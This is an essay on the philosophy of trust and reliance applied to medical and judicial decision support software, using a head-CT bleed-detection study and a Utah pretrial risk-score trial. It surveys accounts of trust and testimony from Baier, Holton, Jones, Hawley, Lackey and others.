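# Trusting Human Advisers and Relying on Automated Decision Support

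## Advice from people and advice from machines

A decision support system is software that gives a diagnosis, a score or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to assess scans and patient records, and courts use them to assess criminal histories. The person receiving the output must decide how far to follow it, as they would with a colleague's advice. Many philosophers hold that we can trust people but only rely on artefacts. If they are right, doctors and judges should treat the software's output differently from a colleague's advice in some way. A medical case and a legal case can help identify that difference.

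### The scan case

An emergency patient has a CT scan of the head, which produces a stack of X-ray cross-sections. The radiologist on call finds nothing abnormal. A program then marks one spot in the same images as a possible bleed, and the radiologist must decide whether to change the reading.

Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, counted such disagreements at a large emergency hospital in Stockholm. Of 3,902 patients scanned in late 2022, 176 had bleeding inside the skull. The on-call radiologist, typically a trainee, missed 24 of these. A senior colleague rereads every scan within a few days, and that second reading caught 16 of the 24. The researchers later ran three commercial programs on the same scans, and the best one flagged 17 of the 24.

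Colleagues and programs, then, recover about the same number of bleeds, but they are very different advisers. A colleague can look up why the patient came in and whether the patient has had surgery on the skull. The programs worked from the image files, and some of their false alarms turned out to be surgical material, calcifications or normal anatomy. A colleague can also explain why a bright patch is blood and not calcium, and the explanation may change either person's mind. The program's nearest equivalent is a heat map or a box around the spot, which doesn't show why the program marked it. Experts who went back to the images found nothing to explain 17 of one program's false marks.

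Unlike a program, a colleague who gives a second reading has a professional reputation to lose by making a mistake. When a program makes a mistake, the law mostly holds the doctor responsible. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI. Radiologists themselves are less sure that this is right. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility for an AI system's error, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

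The program's output can still change how other people judge the doctor. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults, and German physicians, to imagine a malpractice case in which a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected a program's recommended dose. When the program recommended the standard dose, the Americans rated the doctor who accepted it at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and the doctor who rejected it at 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were equivalent. These are ratings of a short story, not verdicts, but they suggest that a doctor takes a risk by rejecting a program's advice when it agrees with ordinary practice.

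### The bail case

After an arrest, a judge must decide whether the person may go home until trial and whether to require money as security. In many American courts, the judge receives a risk score, a number estimating how likely the person is to miss a court date.

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe their randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in four Utah counties. The judge decides on pretrial release online from a written file, without a hearing, so nobody speaks for the defendant or the prosecution. The file holds the charges, the arresting officer's description of the arrest in a paragraph or two, and whatever the judge finds by searching criminal records. In half of the trial the judge also had the PSA printout. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new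 violent arrest. It also shows the inputs, the events in the person's record behind them, and a recommendation from a table of local policy.

Anyone can look up how the scores are calculated. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists nine inputs, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates, with those missed in the last two years listed separately from older ones. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that each input earns points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome, and that race, ethnicity and geography are not used.

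A person, rather than a printout, might tell the judge that this defendant will turn up. *Justice at Risk?* notes that probation officers, psychologists and social workers all carry out risk assessments for courts. An officer who has met the defendant may know about a new job, or that the last missed court date fell in the week of a funeral. The PSA has no input for the reason behind a missed date. But a human adviser also takes in a lot of worthless information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) distinguishes information that people can use and a tool cannot, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as demeanour and the assessor's own fatigue. The Utah judge gets little of either because he or she meets nobody.

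The bail case differs from the scan case in how the advice can be questioned. A judge cannot argue with a printout but can redo its arithmetic by hand, which isn't possible with most people's hunches. The printout's wording is also clearer. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes an instrument that sorts people into six groups with observed reoffending rates from about 5% to about 30%, whereas clinicians often call someone "high risk" without saying what that means. It can therefore be easier to see how the machine's advice was reached than how a person's was.

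According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the judge always makes the final decision and remains responsible for it. In 46.1% of the cases where Utah's judges had the printout, they set cash bail when it recommended release without cash bail. In a further 5.6%, they released someone against the recommendation. The judges overrode the system, meaning they decided to act against its output, about as often as they agreed with it.

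### What goes in, what comes out, and what the reviewer does

The program in the scan case takes an image and produces a mark. Its makers start from scans that radiologists have labelled and adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with very many settings, until its results match the labels. Risk-scoring tools take entries from a record and produce a number. In criminal justice the mathematics is mostly old-fashioned. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, and the PSA's weights appear to come from a standard regression with the results rounded to whole numbers.

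A flag or a rating of "high" is usually based on a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold. No data can settle whether a 35% chance of reoffending is high. A lower threshold catches more of the people who will reoffend but wrongly labels more of those who will not, and choosing between those errors is a matter of values.

Other systems recommend an action. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that identifies infected patients who may do better on a different intravenous fluid. The clinician then gets a prompt in the patient's record to change the fluid order.

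The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject an output before it takes effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies and groups them by how people and programs divide the work. A program may assist a clinician, act as a second reader, order the queue, or pass selected cases to a human. It may also draft a diagnosis code or clinical note, which a person corrects and signs. Regulators expect some such arrangement, and the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and step in.

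It is harder to tell from the figures what reviewers do when they and the program disagree. Järlevi and colleagues calculate that the on-call radiologist together with the best program would have missed 7 bleeds instead of 24, with no extra false alarms, assuming that the radiologist accepts every correct flag and dismisses every wrong one. Real reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, and they may also reject output that is correct.

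These systems are no longer unusual. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals, 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, 55% to help interpret images and 54% for clinical decision support (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices at the end of June 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. The list shows which devices may be sold, but not how many hospitals have bought them. In criminal justice, four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) have adopted the PSA statewide, and many counties and cities use it too. APPR estimates that the total is hundreds of thousands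 of assessments a year. The US Department of Justice's *Risk Assessment Landscape* also tracks risk tools in jails, prisons, parole and probation.

### How good is the adviser?

To grade advice one needs an answer to compare it with. *Ground truth* is the answer that a study treats as correct. *Prevalence* is the share of the people examined who have the condition. *Sensitivity* is the share of those people whom the adviser picks out, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else whom the adviser rightly leaves alone. In Stockholm the prevalence was 176 in 3,902, or 4.5%, and the readers compared like this:

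| | Bleeds found (of 176) | False alarms (in 3,726 scans without a bleed) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call radiologist | 152 | 21 | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| Second radiologist | 168 | 17 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Best program | 159 | 39 | 90.3% | 99.0% |

Of the program's 198 flags, 159 (80%) were correct. That percentage depends on how common bleeds are among the scans. If the same program read 1,000 scans of which only 10 showed a bleed, it would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 990, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct. The choice of program also matters. The other two in the study, both with regulatory clearance in Europe and the United States, found fewer than two-thirds of the bleeds.

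The best program flagged 17 real bleeds among the scans that the on-call radiologist had called normal. It also raised between 18 and 39 false alarms among those scans, depending on how many of its errors the radiologist also made. So a flag that contradicted the radiologist was right between 30% and 49% of the time, which means even 80% is too high for the scan case.

When a program flags something a doctor did not report, we cannot tell from that alone who is more likely to be right. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* describes a program that searched 1,534 heart scans for clots in the lungs. It flagged 15 scans on which the radiologist had reported no clot, and 10 of them had one. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the program and the radiologist differed over the presence, number, size or position of nodules in 546 of 650 scans, and the expert who reviewed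 the differences sided with the original report in all but two.

Ground truth can also be incomplete. The Stockholm experts re-examined only the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or program had not passed as clear, so a bleed that both radiologists and all three programs missed would count as a healthy scan. The problem is worse in the bail case, because defendants who stay in jail cannot miss court, which leaves no outcome to compare with their scores. The Utah trial records a missed date when the court issues an arrest warrant for it. Missed dates are fairly common among people whom courts release. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* gives a typical rate of 10 to 20% per court date, and up to 50% in some places.

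### Depending on a judgement without having the reasons

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer because they assume somebody else has examined the evidence, though very few have examined it themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) describes the layman in such cases as having good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the belief. The layman may be unable to carry out the inquiry, judge the expert's evidence, or even understand it. Hardwig thinks the layman's belief is still rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the culture learned more.

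Patients who ask questions still depend on their doctor's expertise. Hardwig says that questions expose the obvious quack, but that patients would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about a doctor. They can ask other doctors, but then they depend on those doctors too.

Hardwig also holds that the layman's reasons are evidence only for the expert's competence, not for the claim itself. On this view, when two experts conflict, each expert's evidence counts against the other's, but the layman's reasons do not count against anything. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this part of Hardwig's account. Almassi's position looks more natural for the scan case, since a flag from a program with a good record makes a bleed more likely, regardless of who holds the reasons.

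Hardwig's formula fits a program awkwardly. A radiologist may have good grounds for thinking that flags of this kind usually turn out right, but it is much less clear that the program *has* reasons the radiologist lacks, in the way a colleague does. The radiologist and the judge are also not laymen, and have some judgement of their own to weigh against the output.

This leaves three questions. The first is what trust adds to reliance, and whether it makes sense to trust software. To rely on something is to act or reason on the supposition that it will perform as expected, and one can rely on a colleague, a program or a rope. Trust is reliance plus some further attitude, which on most accounts makes betrayal possible and not only disappointment. The second, more practical question is what follows for review, including how much weight a reviewer should give an output, whether to form a view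 before seeing it, and when to override it. The third is what would justify acting on an output that the user cannot check. A radiologist can look again at a spot the software marked, but a judge cannot check a prediction about whether a defendant will appear at a future court date. With some systems, the user can neither test the result nor follow how the software reached it.

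## What trust adds to reliance

Moral philosophers had written little about trust before Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which drew the distinction between trust and reliance that most later work starts from. Baier observed that we can go on relying on people after we have stopped trusting them. If somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, for example, the customers still have to eat, and they may go back because the shop has hired security guards. They can rely on other shoppers being too afraid of the guards to poison the food again, without trusting those shoppers.

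Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, whereas someone who had promised to wake them and overslept would have. Philosophers still use this contrast to distinguish trust from reliance, by asking whether a failure could be a betrayal or only a disappointment.

According to Baier, trust differs from other kinds of reliance because it depends on another person's goodwill toward us. We can rely on people's habits, or on their fear or other motives compatible with ill will, without trusting them. Trust also gives the other person discretion. We let surgeons and plumbers decide how to fix a problem, and we expect a babysitter to know that looking after a child doesn't include painting the nursery purple. This discretion carries a risk, because a careless surgeon can pass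 off a bad result as an honest error of judgement.

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that when we trust people, we rely on them to be competent. They disagree about why we expect those people to use that competence in the way we need. For example, a junior doctor in an emergency department asks a senior radiologist about a bright spot on a head scan. The radiologist looks and says it is calcium, not blood, and the junior doctor sends the patient home. The junior doctor and the patient both count on the radiologist to be able to tell calcium from blood, and also to look properly and to admit it if she isn't sure.

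### Betrayed, or at least let down

Baier's claim was slightly weaker than the test that others took from her: "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Many later authors dropped "or at least let down", and Rowland Stout objects to this in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*. If a goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post and the defender fails to, the goalkeeper feels let down but hardly betrayed. The same goes for a stranger who tells you the wrong time, or an author who misses a journal's deadline. But if the author finishes the promised paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed. Stout argues that betrayal belongs to relationships that depend on loyalty, meaning some exclusive or preferential commitment, and that many trusting relationships don't depend on it.

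Stout counts trust in experts among the kinds that usually carry no risk of betrayal. If that is right, the popular version of the test doesn't fit medical advice well. A radiologist who misreads the scan because she hurried has let the junior doctor down, but "betrayal" seems the right word only for something worse, such as a doctor recommending an implant because the manufacturer is paying for the recommendation.

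Some failures don't even deserve blame. *Self-trust within trust betrayal* describes a person who fails you because an institution they trusted has failed them. Suppose the hospital's archive has filed another patient's old scan under this patient's name, and the radiologist compares the new scan with it. The radiologist has let the junior doctor down but hasn't betrayed anyone, because the radiologist is a victim of the archive's mistake.

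Zac Cogley objects more generally that theorists used feelings of betrayal to detect trust without examining what betrayal is. The test works for clear cases such as Kant's neighbours, but it does little to settle a dispute between theories of trust if those theories define betrayal differently. A more cautious version is that a failure of trust can give us a complaint against someone, mild or serious, while a failure of mere reliance only upsets our plans.

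### Likelihood and self-interest

Some theorists think trust adds almost nothing to reliance. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defines trust as a level of the subjective probability that one agent assigns to another performing some action, when the first agent can't yet monitor the action and it affects what the first agent does. Philosophers call this a risk-assessment view. It is attractive because it explains a good deal of cooperation with very little theory. A patient who picks a surgeon with a low complication rate is doing roughly what Gambetta describes. On this view, the junior doctor in the scan case counts on a high chance that the radiologist has read the scan properly, whatever the radiologist's reason for doing so.

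Kant is a counterexample. His neighbours thought he would very probably appear on time, so on this view they trusted him, and the difference Baier noticed between trust and reliance disappears. Karen Jones argues in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that if any motive will do, "trustworthy" covers people who act from fear, vanity, habit or kindness, and these people have nothing in common except that they are likely to do what others rely on them to do. Calling them trustworthy would not explain their behaviour or help us work out how to make more people trustworthy.

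Even a patient who cares only about the odds of a correct diagnosis has a reason to ask about a radiologist's motives, because different motives stop producing careful work in different circumstances. A radiologist who reads scans carefully for fear of an audit will be less careful when the audits stop.

Russell Hardin, a political theorist, does specify a motive. On his *encapsulated interest* account, I can trust you when I reasonably expect you to treat my interests as part of your own, typically because you want our relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* grants that this may explain many relationships between people who know little about each other except where their self-interest lies. Our junior doctor may know only that the radiologist values her standing with the emergency department, and that a careless reading would damage it.

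The same entry offers a counterexample to Hardin's account. An employer treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He serves most of their interests in order to maintain the relationship, so on Hardin's account he seems trustworthy. If the women found out why he employed them, they would say that he was not. Hardin could reply that the employer ignores their interest in not being an object of his fantasies. But Hardin doesn't require people to take on every interest of those who trust them, and the employer loses nothing by ignoring this one as long as the women don't know.

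Jones uses one of Hardin's own examples to argue against his account. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, an army officer lends regimental money to the merchant Trifonov, and both men profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that the arrangement existed. Jones concludes that Trifonov was never responding to the officer's dependence on him, but was following his own interest, which for a time coincided with the officer's. Hardin can say that his account predicts this, and that the officer should have stopped trusting Trifonov when the posting was about to end. That answer is hard to accept in a hospital. A temporary radiologist on the last night of her contract has no relationship to protect, yet junior doctors don't normally assume that her readings are no longer trustworthy.

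### Goodwill and its critics

The employer case doesn't count against Baier's account, because the employer's motive isn't goodwill. On her account, the junior doctor counts on the radiologist to care at least a little about the patient or the colleague who is asking. Critics have argued both that goodwill isn't enough for trust and that trust doesn't require it.

Richard Holton's counterexample is a confidence trickster who invents a sick child to get money from you. The trickster relies on your goodwill but doesn't trust you. Cogley replies that trusting people involves believing that they *owe* us goodwill, and the trickster doesn't believe this about you.

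Jones discusses unwelcome trust in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). Suppose a slight acquaintance starts trusting you to act as a close friend. You may well object to being counted on, even though the acquaintance's high opinion of your goodwill is, if anything, flattering. Jones therefore argues that the person who trusts expects goodwill from the other and also expects her to be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her.

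Other critics deny that trust needs goodwill at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Onora O'Neill, a philosopher who has written on trust in medicine, among others, for the point that we can trust people without presuming that they have goodwill. The radiologist may find the junior doctor irritating and never meet the patient, yet still read every scan with the same care. Patients seem able to trust such a doctor completely, on the basis of professionalism alone.

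One can save the goodwill account by counting conscientiousness, honesty and integrity as forms of goodwill. Jones once defended this broad reading. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* abandons it, because "goodwill" then means only having some positive motive, which might not be directed at the person who trusts.

### Holton's participant stance

Holton (1994) focuses on the person who trusts rather than the motive of the person trusted. He holds that we can rely on something happening while doubting that it will. He describes trust as reliance from a *participant stance*, an idea from P. F. Strawson's work on resentment. We take this stance toward people when we treat them as answerable to us rather than just predicting or managing them. Trusting someone means being ready to feel betrayed if she fails us and grateful if she doesn't.

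Holton illustrates what trust adds to reliance with a rock climbing example. If you can steady yourself with a rope or your partner's hand, and you think the two are equally safe, you have an extra reason to take the hand, because trusting your partner moves the relationship forward a little. You could also resent your partner for letting go, whereas you would have nobody to resent if the rope snapped.

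This account fits the case of the trickster well, since he will be annoyed if you keep your money but will not feel betrayed. It also fits the case of the radiologist who has no goodwill, because the junior doctor still counts on a careful reading and is ready to hold a careless one against the radiologist.

Stout's goalkeeper is a counterexample because the case involves trust without a readiness to feel betrayed. Holton could widen the readiness to include feeling let down. Stout's further objection, that accounts of this kind leave betrayal itself unexplained, is harder to answer. These accounts describe how people feel when trust fails, but not what entitles them to feel that way. This matters because people also get angry at printers. Anyone who thinks that this anger is a mistake, but that anger at a lazy radiologist is not, needs to explain what the radiologist has that the printer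 lacks. Jones and Katherine Hawley both offer an answer.

### Responding to someone who counts on you

Jones asks why we need a concept of trust when we already have one of reliance. We can protect ourselves from a river by building embankments, but the river cannot anticipate what we will do. A dog can, and may change its behaviour when another dog signals an attack. When people decide what to do, they can also take into account that somebody else's plans depend on them. Jones thinks we have the words "trust" and "trustworthy" to pick out this kind of response and encourage it.

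In Jones's sense, you count on someone when your plans depend on an expectation about her that will leave you worse off if it turns out false. Someone is trustworthy for you in some area if she is competent in it and would treat your counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason can be outweighed, though not easily, so a trustworthy person who fails you will have an excuse.

This explains why so many motives had looked like candidates. A friend responds to your dependence out of affection, and a physician may do so out of conscientiousness. But a frightened person keeps track of what you want only to predict when you will punish her. If she comes to believe that you can't punish her this time, the fact that you are counting on her won't move her to act. Jones makes the same objection to self-interest.

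In the scan case, the junior doctor counts on the radiologist to look carefully *because* a colleague and a patient depend on the answer. But professionals often work from routine, and a radiologist on her fortieth scan of the night may not be thinking about anyone. Jones allows that a trustworthy person needn't have the thought "they are counting on me" in those words, and might say only "it's what I always do". That is sensible, but it makes the radiologist more like Kant on his walk. The difference between them must lie in what she would do if something disrupted her routine, for example if the junior doctor called as she was about to leave.

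### Commitment

For Hawley, you trust a person with a task when you believe she is committed to it and you count on her to keep that commitment, whatever her motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is a bad judge of quantities. You eat the leftovers and come to rely on them. If he brings less one day, you go hungry but have no grounds for complaint. Now suppose the two of you enjoy eating together, he tells you what he plans to bring tomorrow, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing, you can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology.

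The lunch case is also a problem for Jones's definition. Suppose the colleague learns that you have been counting on his leftovers and eats them all anyway. He hasn't treated your dependence as a compelling reason, so by Jones's definition he isn't trustworthy for you about lunch. That sounds unfair to someone who never offered you lunch. Jones can answer that trustworthiness in this sense is less than a virtue, so lacking it toward some people in some matters need not be a fault. Hawley's verdict is still closer to what most people would say.

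According to *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Hawley thought philosophers had neglected or misunderstood distrust. On Hawley's account, you distrust someone when you believe she has a commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. Where there is no commitment, as with the colleague with the leftovers or a shelf that holds a vase, neither trust nor distrust fits. If the shelf gives way, you may be disappointed, but it makes no sense to feel betrayed.

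The best counterexamples to Hawley's account are people who trust without any thought of commitments. Infants trust this way, and Baier insists that a theory of trust should not require concepts that a small child lacks. Baier also describes trusting strangers in lonely library stacks not to attack, though none of them has promised anything. A defender of Hawley can say that people who use a public library tacitly commit to this, but the more commitments we find in this way, the less they explain. The infant's case is harder to answer, unless we treat its confidence as a precursor to trust rather than trust itself.

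Neither problem arises for the radiologist, who took on one commitment when she accepted the job and another when she agreed to look at the scan. Whether or not she likes the junior doctor and the patient, they count on her to meet those commitments. For professional advice, Hawley's account seems to face the fewest difficulties.

It leaves open what the commitment covers. Suppose the radiologist was asked only about bleeding and notices a small, probably harmless cyst. Mentioning it may lead to pointless tests, but leaving it out may look negligent. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, argues that no existing theory explains enough about what trustworthiness requires when the trusted person has discretion. Israel (2025), in *Navigating Vagueness*, proposes that we trust people to follow the rules that make up a relationship rather than to perform particular actions.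 On that view, the junior doctor trusts the radiologist to act as radiologists should toward the doctors who consult them, and the profession's standards would help the radiologist decide whether to mention the cyst.

### Why monitoring may reduce trust

Trust seems to disappear when monitoring goes far enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case like this one: you trust a friend to drive your car straight home after work, and then you secretly follow the car all the way. Philosophers give several reasons why trust would disappear.

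Trust involves accepting that the other person could harm something you care about, and leaving her some freedom in how she looks after it. Close monitoring removes both the risk and the freedom. Baier describes a husband who believes that only fear of punishment keeps his wife caring for the children as he wishes. He has stopped trusting her and relies on his threats, so the sensible thing for him to do is cut her discretion to almost nothing. As long as he leaves her any, he has to trust her to some extent.

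Monitoring also requires a different frame of mind from trust, because someone who checks up on a friend has to stay open to conclusions that trust would rule out. Jones argued in 1996 that the optimism in trust limits the conclusions we are willing to draw about a person. It "gives rise to selective interpretation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), which is why trusting people are easier to fool.

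Monitoring can also damage a sound relationship. Writers who make this point often quote Baier's remark that trust is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", though Baier was referring more narrowly to examining each party's reasons for relying on the other.

None of this shows that trust rules out every precaution. If you lend your car to a teenager and buy extra insurance, you protect yourself without watching the teenager. Baier also recognised that trust can be excessive. *Baier's Hume* lists two ways trust can go wrong: there can be so little that people check constantly, or so much that any check seems an insult.

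The Stockholm hospital, where a senior colleague rereads every scan within a few days, falls somewhere between these faults. Trainees have discretion because their readings still guide treatment during the night. And because the hospital checks everybody, its checks don't single anyone out for doubt, as secretly rereading one trainee's scans would. Part of the drawback of monitoring is therefore what it means to the person being monitored. Checking one thermometer against another only takes time, because a thermometer can't be offended.

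### Deciding to rely and deciding to trust

If someone offers you £100 to cross a rope bridge, you have a reason to rely on the bridge and may decide to do so. If they offer you £100 to trust the guide, you can follow him across, but the money won't make you trust him. Baier makes a similar point about the invitation "Trust me!", which most adults cannot accept at will. We either trust the speaker already or want to know why we should.

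*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for anyone who thinks that trust is a kind of reliance. We rely for reasons that show relying to be worthwhile, but we don't trust for reasons that show trusting to be worthwhile. The paper's solution is that reliance consists in action, while trust consists in a belief held from a participant stance. We act for practical reasons but believe on the basis of evidence. On this view, trust is a possible reason to rely, not reliance with something added.

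Holton disagrees, because he thinks we can decide to trust, as the climber does in taking a partner's hand. Parents also seem to decide to trust when they lend a teenager the car in the hope of making the teenager more responsible, though they half expect the teenager to damage it. Philosophers call this *therapeutic trust*. Stout suggests describing such cases by separating trusting behaviour from the attitude of trust, since people can have either without the other. Soldiers with no better option may surrender to an enemy they deeply distrust, and in doing so they trust the enemy not to shoot. The parents likewise act in a trusting way without having the attitude.

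Stout's distinction is useful in a hospital, where people often have to depend on whoever is there. A patient who needs surgery at three in the morning has an excellent reason to rely on the only surgeon in the building, but that reason is no evidence that the surgeon is trustworthy. Similarly, a department can instruct junior doctors to follow the senior radiologist's reading but not to trust her, although it can give them evidence, such as her record.

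The accounts also differ over what kinds of things we can trust. Jones held in 1996 that we can trust only things with wills, and counted firms and government bodies among them but not machinery. Gambetta's definition mentions "agents" but doesn't depend on their being agents, since we can estimate the probability of anything. Some philosophers, including C. Thi Nguyen, defend wider notions of trust that include trust in objects, such as the ground under our feet.

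| Account | What it adds to reliance | What a breach warrants | What a thing must be like to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Nothing except a high enough estimate that the other will do it | A lower estimate next time | Predictable |
| Encapsulated interest | A reasonable expectation that the other's self-interest includes our interests | A new view of where the other's interests lie | Has interests of its own, including one in keeping the relationship |
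| Goodwill | Dependence on the other's goodwill toward us | Feeling let down, or betrayed | Has a will, and so can bear someone good or ill will |
| Participant stance | Readiness to feel betrayed or grateful | Feeling betrayed | A fitting target of resentment and gratitude |
| Responsiveness | An expectation that the other will treat our counting on her as a compelling reason | A demand for an excuse, and a charge of untrustworthiness if there is none | Can recognise that someone is counting on it and act for that reason |
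| Commitment | A belief that the other has a commitment to do it | Feeling betrayed, and expecting an apology | Can have commitments, and meet or break them |

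## Taking someone's word and reading an instrument

The junior doctor who asks about the bright spot on the scan relies on the radiologist's answer being true. Philosophers call such an answer *testimony*, their term for telling someone that something is so, as a source of belief. The term includes everyday statements, such as a stranger's directions to your hotel, as well as sworn evidence in court.

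The junior doctor could also infer what the radiologist thinks without asking her. If the radiologist looks at the scan and goes back to her coffee, that is decent evidence that the spot is harmless, because radiologists who see a fresh bleed usually make a phone call. Philosophers disagree about whether her saying "it's calcium" gives the junior doctor a different kind of reason to believe the spot is harmless, or only better evidence.

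### What a speaker adds by telling

On the *assurance view*, being told something gives you a reason to believe it that isn't ordinary evidence. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that this reason comes from the speaker taking responsibility for the truth of what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives one argument for the distinction. Your fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that you were there whether or not you meant to leave it, but you can assure someone of something only if you mean to.

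*Testimony and Trust* (Faulkner, 2020) retells two cases from the philosopher Paul Grice that Moran builds on. In one, Mr X sees a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the other, somebody draws the scene for him. The photograph would inform Mr X even if he found it lying around, but the drawing is only a doodle to him unless he sees that the artist means him to believe what it shows, and treats that intention as a reason to believe it. This seems a poor reason, since we don't usually do things just because somebody would like us to. Moran answers that a speaker also makes herself accountable for the truth of what she says.

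Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation. You look as if you need to know the time, and a woman tells you it's noon. If you behave as though she had given you no reason to think so, you slight her. You wouldn't slight her if you had only overheard her telling somebody else, or if you doubted her watch because you had seen her bang it against a lamp-post. Hinchman concludes that she offers you a right to believe her by addressing you, and that you gain this right by understanding what she is doing rather than by studying her record. She also takes on a burden, because if somebody challenges you about the time and she can't give a reason for what she said, you can complain that she misled you.

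In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel uses "passing the buck" to mean referring a challenge to the person whose word you took. This is common in hospitals. If a consultant asks how a junior doctor knows that a spot is calcium, the junior doctor can properly answer "the radiologist told me", and the consultant can take the question to the radiologist. If the junior doctor had instead inferred it from evidence, they would have to defend the inference themselves. Defenders of the assurance view argue that opponents who treat testimony as evidence can't explain this difference, because people are responsible for how they handle evidence.

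Lies are a problem for this account, since a liar also wants you to believe her because she said so. Faulkner responds by adding trust. A hearer who trusts the speaker assumes she really does accept the responsibility she appears to accept, and believes her for that reason.

The trust involved must be of the right kind, and Faulkner distinguishes two kinds. *Predictive trust* means relying on something and believing that things will turn out as expected. You can trust in this sense that the ice will hold, or that a colleague who always comes in early will be there to open the door. If the colleague is late one morning, you have no complaint. *Affective trust* involves expecting something *of* a person, who can then let you down. Faulkner tests the distinction with a lucky guess. If the radiologist said "calcium" without looking properly and happened to be right, the patient would be fine,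 but a junior doctor who found out would still feel let down.

### Does the assurance make the belief any better?

Jennifer Lackey objects to the assurance view with a case about an eavesdropper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say. Your friend assured only you, yet Evelyn seems to have equally good grounds to believe the shop is open. The same goes for a nurse at the next desk who hears the radiologist say "calcium".

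Lackey's own view combines two rivals of the assurance view. *Reductionists* treat a statement as evidence, which hearers should assess using what they know about the speaker, as they would assess a thermometer reading. *Reliabilists* hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and they count as part of that process how the speaker came to make the statement and how well the hearer filters out lies and mistakes. Lackey requires that the hearer have a positive reason to accept the statement and that the speaker actually be reliable. The speaker needn't believe the statement. In one of Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher gives pupils knowledge of evolution that the teacher doesn't have.

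If Lackey is right, a radiologist's opinion and a program's flag support a belief in much the same way, and a doctor should compare them by their reliability. But reliability can't be all that matters, because the hearer may know nothing about it. Suppose Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one road and Umar tells you that another road is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but you have no reason to trust one over the other. Some versions of reliabilism imply that you are justified in believing only Rebecca, which seems wrong. Similarly, if a hospital installed two of the programs from the Stockholm study without seeing any figures on their reliability, its doctors would have no grounds for accepting the good program's flags and dismissing the bad one's.

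Lackey also points out that we choose whom to trust. If we chose without any beliefs about who is trustworthy, we would be right only by luck, and if we do have such beliefs, they seem to provide the justification. Faulkner concedes that background beliefs may be enough to justify every belief we actually get from other people. But a hearer with plenty of evidence can still base a belief on the speaker's word, and Faulkner thinks this is a separate reason. This may well describe how people listen to each other, but it doesn't show that the separate reason makes the belief any more likely to be true.

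Nickel offers two better answers. The first is that people who know they may have to justify a statement are more careful about making it, so assurance can improve reliability. The second is that a speaker can take the listener's standards into account. Suppose Henrik wonders whether the food in the fridge is still edible, and a brain-wave detector shows that Serena believes it is. He still may not know whether he should eat it, because he has just had food poisoning and her standards may be laxer than his. If Serena *tells* him the food is edible, she can allow for that. In the same way, a radiologist who knows that the patient is about to go home can look harder before saying "calcium", whereas a program's makers choose its threshold before they know anything about the patient.

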